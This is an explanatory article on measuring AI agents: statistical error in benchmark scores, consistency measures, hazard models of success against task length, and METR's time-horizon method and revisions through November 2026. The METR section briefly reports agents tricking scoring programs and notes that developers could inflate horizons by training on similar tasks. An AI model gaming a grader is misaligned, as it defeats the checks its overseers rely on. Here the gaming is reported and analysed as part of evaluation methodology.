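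Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained by different methods from the same starting point. An unpaired analysis could not tell them apart. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five successive saved versions of each model. Pairing had already removed most of the uncertainty that came from the tasks, so most of what remained was variation that averaging could reduce.

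Wang also compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb for single runs, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points for scores near 50%. By this rule, a lead of less than about 4.4 points between two single runs isn't significant at the 5% level.

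For conclusions about new tasks, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks:

N ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (ω² + V_run,A/m + V_run,B/m) / δ²

V_run,A and V_run,B are the two agents' within-task variances, and ω² measures how much the gap between their success rates varies from task to task. Suppose both agents resemble DeepSWE-preview and their success rates are correlated at 0.8 across tasks. Nine runs on each of 500 tasks would then be enough to detect a difference of 3.3 points on new tasks, compared with two points on the same tasks. Detecting a two-point difference on new tasks would take about 1,400 tasks with nine runs each, or 5,300 tasks with one run each.

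### Tasks that resemble each other

These calculations treat tasks as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong, so the questions provide less information than 9,622 independent ones would. Accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled for a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages.

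SWE-bench Verified has the same structure, because its 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. An agent that handles one project's conventions well may do better on all of that project's tasks. If each group has k tasks and results within a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The 12 projects average about 42 tasks each, so even a correlation of 0.05 would triple the variance and raise the single-run standard error in the DeepSWE-preview example from 2.1 to 3.7 points. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and 12 projects are too few to estimate the actual correlation precisely. Pairing reduces the problem when both agents do well on the same projects.

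Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so running 500 tasks ten times each does not give 5,000 independent results. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard error is 0.5 points for rerunning the same 500 tasks and 1.6 points for running a new set of 500. Putting N = 5,000 into the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives 0.7 points, which would be correct for 5,000 different tasks run once each.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations were 40–60% too low.

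### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose publishing a measure of consistency alongside accuracy. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = V_task / (V_task + V_run)

Medical researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. An ICC of 1 means that an agent gets the same result every time it repeats a given task, while an ICC of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for it and its results differ only by chance. DeepSWE-preview has an ICC of about 0.5. Mustahsan and colleagues, following clinical guidelines, call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

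The study tested two older OpenAI models with web search, running each question 64 times. The questions came from GAIA, which tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
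| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, so it can fall even when a gain in accuracy is real. Mustahsan and colleagues are therefore too strict when they conclude that developers replacing one agent with another should trust a gain only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent within questions than GPT-4o (V_run was about 0.09 against 0.06), but V_task changed more, halving from 0.174 to 0.088. An agent that begins to solve the hard questions can have a lower ICC just because its success rates vary less from question to question. The standard error of the difference is a better guide to whether a gain is real, and V_run measures inconsistency more directly.

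The researchers also found that the ICC took 8–16 runs per question to settle on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on Level 3. GPT-4o's estimated ICC on Level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall occurs because they estimate V_task as the variance of the observed task averages, which still includes V_run/m of noise after m runs. Subtracting that noise would remove most of the drift.

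### More tasks or more runs?

For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks gives a more precise prediction for new tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by writing the total number of runs as N × m, for N tasks run m times each. The standard error for new tasks is √(V_task/N + V_run/(N × m)), so when the total is fixed, adding tasks reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In the DeepSWE-preview example, 5,000 runs give a standard error of 1.6 points with 500 tasks run ten times each, and 0.7 points with 5,000 tasks run once each. Most testers are limited to the tasks already in a benchmark, and once they have used them all, they can reduce the error only by repeating tasks.

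When a benchmark is small, the confidence interval can stay wide even after many runs of each question. GAIA Level 3 has 26 questions. After 64 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's 44% accuracy still stretched from 28% to 60%.

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent model three times with nearly the same recipe. The three versions' scores differed by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on smaller benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a spread of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.0 points on 127 tasks and 4.7 on 50, close to the observed spreads. The versions differed slightly in training length and learning rate, so part of the spread may reflect real differences between them.

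Raoof and colleagues also tested one of the three versions twice. Most of its scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but its score on a 50-task finance benchmark changed by about 11. They attribute the larger change to the small number of tasks. But with three runs per task, variation between runs would give the difference a standard error of at most 6 points, so 11 is rather large. The finance agent also relies on outside search services, which may have returned different results the second time.

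Some agent benchmark designers accept having few tasks because the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang agrees that a single success can be strong evidence when the task is a famous open problem. But once several agents can solve some of a benchmark's tasks, the differences between their scores are as noisy as on any other test. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has 89 tasks. If an agent scores 50% in a single run, that score has a standard error of 5.3 points as an estimate of how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. Wang criticises the benchmark's published error bars because they include only variation between runs, not between tasks.

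### Is repetition worth the cost?

Running every test three times costs about three times as much. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three methods with a baseline on two benchmarks and four agent configurations. Running every combination three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers instead repeated all eight baselines and nine of the 24 combinations that used a method, and ran the other 15 once. They used the nine repeated combinations to check that results varied about as much with a method as they did in the baselines, then used the baselines' spread to judge the single runs. Jarmak warns against going further and borrowing an estimate of the spread from another model or set of tasks, because the spread depends on both.

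Bjarnason and colleagues accept that cost is an obstacle, especially for university groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Large differences also take few runs to detect. At σ = 1.5, two runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of five points, and one is enough for ten. A single run at each temperature would have been enough to detect the 11-point gap between DeepSWE-preview's scores at temperatures 1.0 and 0 in nano-agent.

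The cost objection is strongest for differences of one or two points, which may not be worth detecting. Jarmak advises testers to choose in advance the smallest difference that would change their decision and plan the number of runs around it. If nobody would switch agents for a one-point gain, testers have no reason to pay for 36 runs of each. Testers who cannot afford enough runs can report the smallest difference their test could have detected, so that readers don't mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that the agents are equal.

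A team that needs one good piece of work may not have to rank agents. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best valid program from three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, close to the 0.0091 rise in the average from switching to the larger model.

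## Do agents become less consistent as tasks get longer?

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so they are also less likely to succeed several times in a row. Their runs don't necessarily agree less, though, because an agent that fails a long task every time is perfectly consistent. On harder tasks, some models' runs agree more and others' agree less. Most studies also compare long tasks with different, shorter ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

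### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose agent A solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, although A is completely consistent and B is as inconsistent as possible. Testers can tell them apart with **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and **pass^k**, the probability that all k attempts succeed, each averaged over tasks.

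| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B: solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. In customer service, each customer gets only one attempt, so pass^k suits it better. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 customer service test. Khanal and colleagues cite its finding that GPT-4o, now long out of date, solved 61% of the shopping tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

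If cᵢ of the m runs on task i succeed, and m is at least k, the estimates are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, so the second formula gives the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8%. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power would give 17%. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formulas are valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

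Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five attempts would give mixed results. It is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2.

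If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly impossible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that when repeated runs share a condition such as the task's difficulty, pass^k is always at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. The gap between the two indicates how much the tasks differ.

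### A constant chance of failure

The simplest theory of task length is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's results, with time measured in human working minutes. Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ per minute, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

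S(t) = exp(−λt)

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

t_p = −ln(p)/λ

Dividing the horizon for one success rate by the horizon for another cancels λ:

t_p / t_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of 1 minute 44 seconds.

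The 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This theory fitted METR's early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore 0.25 times the 50% horizon, compared with the predicted 0.32.

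The theory doesn't account for agents recovering from mistakes, which, as shown earlier, can stop the success rate from falling as a run gets longer. Ord took the theory's good fit to the data as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering.

It also assumes that every hour of human work carries the same risk, even if individual steps differ. Some two-hour tasks consist of one hard decision and a lot of routine typing. Doubling the typing would roughly double the predicted hazard while barely changing the agent's real chance of success.

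The last omission is tasks that the agent can never do. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a constant hazard, it would succeed on each of these tasks 40–63% of the time, and six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3–7% of the time.

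METR normally runs each task six times, so succeeding every time doesn't mean that success was certain. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. Even so, a 50% success rate at a given task length mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly luck within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result from Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

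### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

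The choice of curve matters most when users need high reliability. Under a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 6 seconds, compared with 104 seconds under a constant hazard. METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which Ord notes gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Hamilton found that the log-logistic and the Weibull fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

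A hazard that appears to fall as tasks get longer doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks at every length, and eight hours on the other half. It solves 71% of one-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would predict only 25% at four hours and 6% at eight, so the hazard seems to fall with time. It is actually constant within every task, and only seems to fall because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

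Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the curve alone can't rule it out, because any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. Such a curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises.

If every task has its own constant hazard and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at all lengths, succeeding four times in a row is like succeeding once on a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría measured it in METR's data and found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than constant hazards allow, which suggests that an agent's chance of success on a given kind of task drops more sharply with length than the theory predicts.

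Zhao's own analysis of METR's runs found no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks. It pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be tested the same way in the newer data. That finding is fragile, since none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that people had actually been timed on. Zhao also had to assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be checked with METR's data.

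### How success declines in different kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues designed their benchmark around task length. They divided its 396 tasks equally among three domains (software engineering, web research and document processing) and four lengths (up to 5 minutes, 5–30 minutes, 30–120 minutes, and over two hours). The lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample of tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs.

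The study proposes four measures:

- The **reliability decay curve** plots pass^k against task length.
- The **variance amplification factor** is the ratio of variances discussed earlier, which mostly restates the success rates.
- The **graceful degradation score** gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and a run earns the weights of the parts it completes. In a task about a program that queries its database too often, finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.
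- The **meltdown onset point** is meant to find the step at which an agent stops working coherently. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. A meltdown begins when H rises above 1.711 bits.

Khanal and colleagues define the decay curve with pass^k, but their published curves show pass@1, which measures how often agents succeed at each task length, not whether repeated runs agree. In the simpler scaffold, the average pass@1 over the ten models fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% and then 51% as tasks got longer, and was 52% on the longest.

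Partial-credit scores, averaged over the models, differed by type of work:

| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores for software halved, while scores for document processing barely changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25.

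A model's score on short tasks was also a poor predictor of its score on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 95%, but solved only 67% of the longest. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% to 80%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were within about one percentage point of each other on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but they assume that medium tasks take twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. When task length is measured by how long humans take, success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant failure rate would have reduced DeepSeek V3's success rate from 93% on the shortest tasks to 17% or less on the longest, but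 it still solved 80% of them.

The meltdown results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 scored best on the longest tasks but also had the most meltdowns, in 19% and 13% of runs. The researchers suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. But the measure itself may be flawed. Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, so a run crosses the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls, which can be sensible. An agent stuck repeating one command has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses one of the clearest signs of a breakdown.

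### Agreement between runs on harder tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agreement directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with faults and rewording, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm. They ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, the test of general assistants, and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier check for errors.

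Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

where p̂ᵢ is the share of runs that solved task i. It equals 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With only five runs it reads somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and often split very unevenly by luck.

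Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' consistency across GAIA's three difficulty levels. As tasks got harder, consistency usually moved in one direction, rising steadily for some models and falling for others, although they had thought that runs might disagree most on medium tasks. They suggest that consistency rises when a model nearly always fails the hard tasks. For most models, the amount of computing an agent used became less predictable on complex tasks.

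The GAIA results of Mustahsan and colleagues, given earlier, include an example of each pattern. Converted to the same scale, they show that GPT-4o's outcome consistency rose from 0.69 on Level 1 to 0.83 on Level 3, while GPT-5's fell from 0.78 to 0.64. GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3 because it sometimes solved those tasks, whereas GPT-4o failed 93% of the time.

A buyer who needs dependable work should therefore look at pass^k as well as agreement. GPT-4o's high consistency on Level 3 isn't useful, because it comes from repeated failure.

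These results concern task difficulty, which differs from task length. A GAIA question can be hard because it requires an obscure fact or an awkward combination of tools. Rabanser and colleagues note that runs on existing benchmarks last minutes, and they leave sessions of several hours or days to future work.

### Experiments that vary length itself

To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to give the same agent shorter and longer versions of the same task. But METR's suite and the benchmark by Khanal and colleagues use different tasks at each length. Hamilton points out that length and difficulty are so closely linked in METR's data that a horizon describes both.

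Results from early in a run suggest that task difficulty may play a part. In a study by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part of the task in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. A simpler explanation is that the first part of a long task is already harder, because the agent faces a larger codebase or more documents from the start.

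Zhao varied task length in a controlled experiment. A model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it had to multiply by one coefficient, add another, and report the result. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

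The effect appeared in three more sets of problems. One of these tested a second model, gpt-oss-20b, at lengths of 48 and 96 steps, and accuracy on the shared steps was 32 percentage points lower in the 96-step version.

Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. With the lists kept at 48 entries, asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the drop, and asking for more results also lowered accuracy. Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up a long job this way works only if someone can check the intermediate result.

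In this experiment, length alone made the same steps harder. This result also undermines an assumption behind hazard estimates from METR's data, that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. But the model was solving arithmetic problems without tools or an environment, so it had no feedback to learn from and nothing to repair. Zhao cites three other groups that have varied length or scored individual steps in controlled experiments: Sinha and colleagues, Serval, and Hou and colleagues.

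Agent benchmarks could run the same test. Zhao suggests building tasks of different lengths with identical opening steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance. This would take little extra work for a benchmark that already repeats its runs.

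## What does a "time horizon" measure, and how firm are its numbers?

A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do by how long the task would take a skilled person. This makes it possible to compare agents released years apart, and METR's graph of horizons against release dates shows fast, steady growth. The rate of growth is fairly well established, but the individual horizons are much less certain. The true figure for a leading agent could easily be half or twice the published one.

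### From timed tasks to a curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 of them are software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from the HCAST collection, five are research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and 66 are software actions that take a person less than a minute.

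METR then times skilled people on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three attempts succeed, in one, two and four hours, it counts the task as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's estimate instead.

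Once an agent has finished its runs, reviewers check whether any of them tricked the scoring program and whether the agent had enough tokens. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. This is a smooth S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

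The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Solving for t at a required success rate q gives the horizon:

t_q = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

At q = 50% the inner logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At q = 80% it is ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon times 2^(−1.386/β).

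Suppose the fit gives α = 4.835 and β = 0.7. The 50% horizon is then 2^6.907, or 120 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 120 × 2^(−1.98), or 30 minutes. With this value of β, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
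| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The horizons of 59 and 15 minutes given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply almost exactly this slope. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, because similar tasks add less information and the 228 tasks fall into only 79 families.

To measure progress, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons:

log₂(h) = a + d/D

Here h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date in days, and D is the doubling time. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98 (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026), so release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of h. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the individual horizons, so it doesn't force the points onto a line.

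### Human working time, not running time

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR at first gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the task, not the time the agent spends on it, so METR rejects many readers' interpretation that the agent can work alone for nearly five hours. Agents usually work faster than people, so a successful run on a task that takes a person five hours might last an hour. An agent can also run all day without solving a problem.

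The figure also doesn't apply to every kind of five-hour job. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but at different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because METR's test tasks are tidier than most paid work.

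### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily trick it. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than in the original suite, and used estimates for the other 26.

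METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Six of them appear below, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
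| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples, with repeats, from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and looks at how much the horizon varies. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, even GPT-5's, which rose by more than an hour. The new estimate for the later GPT-4 version, 3.6 minutes, fell just below the old lower limit.

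Because the oldest models' horizons fell and the newest models' rose, the line through them became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Between the later GPT-4 version and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled 5.1 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the revised one.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It also switched to different software for running the tests, but three models that it ran on the revised suite with both programs had very similar horizons. The new doubling time lies within the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days. This would be more reassuring if all the tasks were new, because the interval allows for an entirely new set, but the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks likely come from a slightly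 different range of difficulty, so the revised graph measures a slightly different thing. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and statistical methods can't make up for that.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it solves. Critics thought the suite had too few informative tasks even in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where leading models' horizons then fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could inflate its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar problems. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes data from the preceding six years and similar trends in other datasets. That evidence supports the long-run trend but doesn't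 make any single model's horizon more accurate.

The shortage became acute in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

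A rough calculation shows why the interval was so wide. Suppose 20 tasks of about 12 hours each determined where the curve crosses 50%, and the agent always solved ten of them and never solved the other ten. Its 50% success rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With β at 0.7, an error twice that size would move the horizon by a factor of about 2.4, from 12 hours down to 5 or up to 29. The actual upper limit was higher, probably because β was also uncertain and the suite had almost no tasks longer than 12 hours for testing where the agent would fail.

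Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. This is probably because a strong agent's fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. Its horizon then depends on the curve's slope beyond the data, and a slight change in that slope moves the crossing a long way.

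On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Nguyen and Fithian note that this was the last model METR added to that version of the graph. METR's list of recent models without time horizons included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover skills that matter for AI research and development, which they describe in the rest of the title as "getting harder to measure". They added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology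 Review report, they also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and agents did worse on these.

Time horizons kept growing on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

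That doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) can look like a speedup or a slowdown, depending on which years and tasks it is compared with. News reports compared it with a doubling every four months on the earlier graph, which matches METR's 131 days for models released since 2023. METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, or nearly seven months. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days in the January revision, which is faster than the 3.6-month doubling.

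The new estimate of roughly 40 hours fits the previous one. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours in February grows to 40 hours in a little over six months. But the February estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so almost any later figure would have fit. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By March Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The new estimate is well above the January forecast and well below the March one, though the comparison is loose because the task suite changed.

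METR's main caution about the new horizons is that most of the human times behind them are estimates, because measuring them takes so much skilled labour. Timing four people on a single 40-hour task takes 160 hours even if all four succeed, and 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours.

If experts estimate 40 hours for tasks that really take 20, a model with a published horizon of 40 hours has a true horizon of 20. The doubling time can also be wrong if the error grows with task length. Suppose the experts are right about 10-hour tasks but estimate twice the true time for 40-hour tasks. A model family that moves from 10 to 40 hours on the graph then appears to have doubled its horizon twice, but has doubled it only once. If each apparent doubling took 3.6 months, the true doubling time over that stretch would be 7.2 months.

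### How far errors in human times move the results

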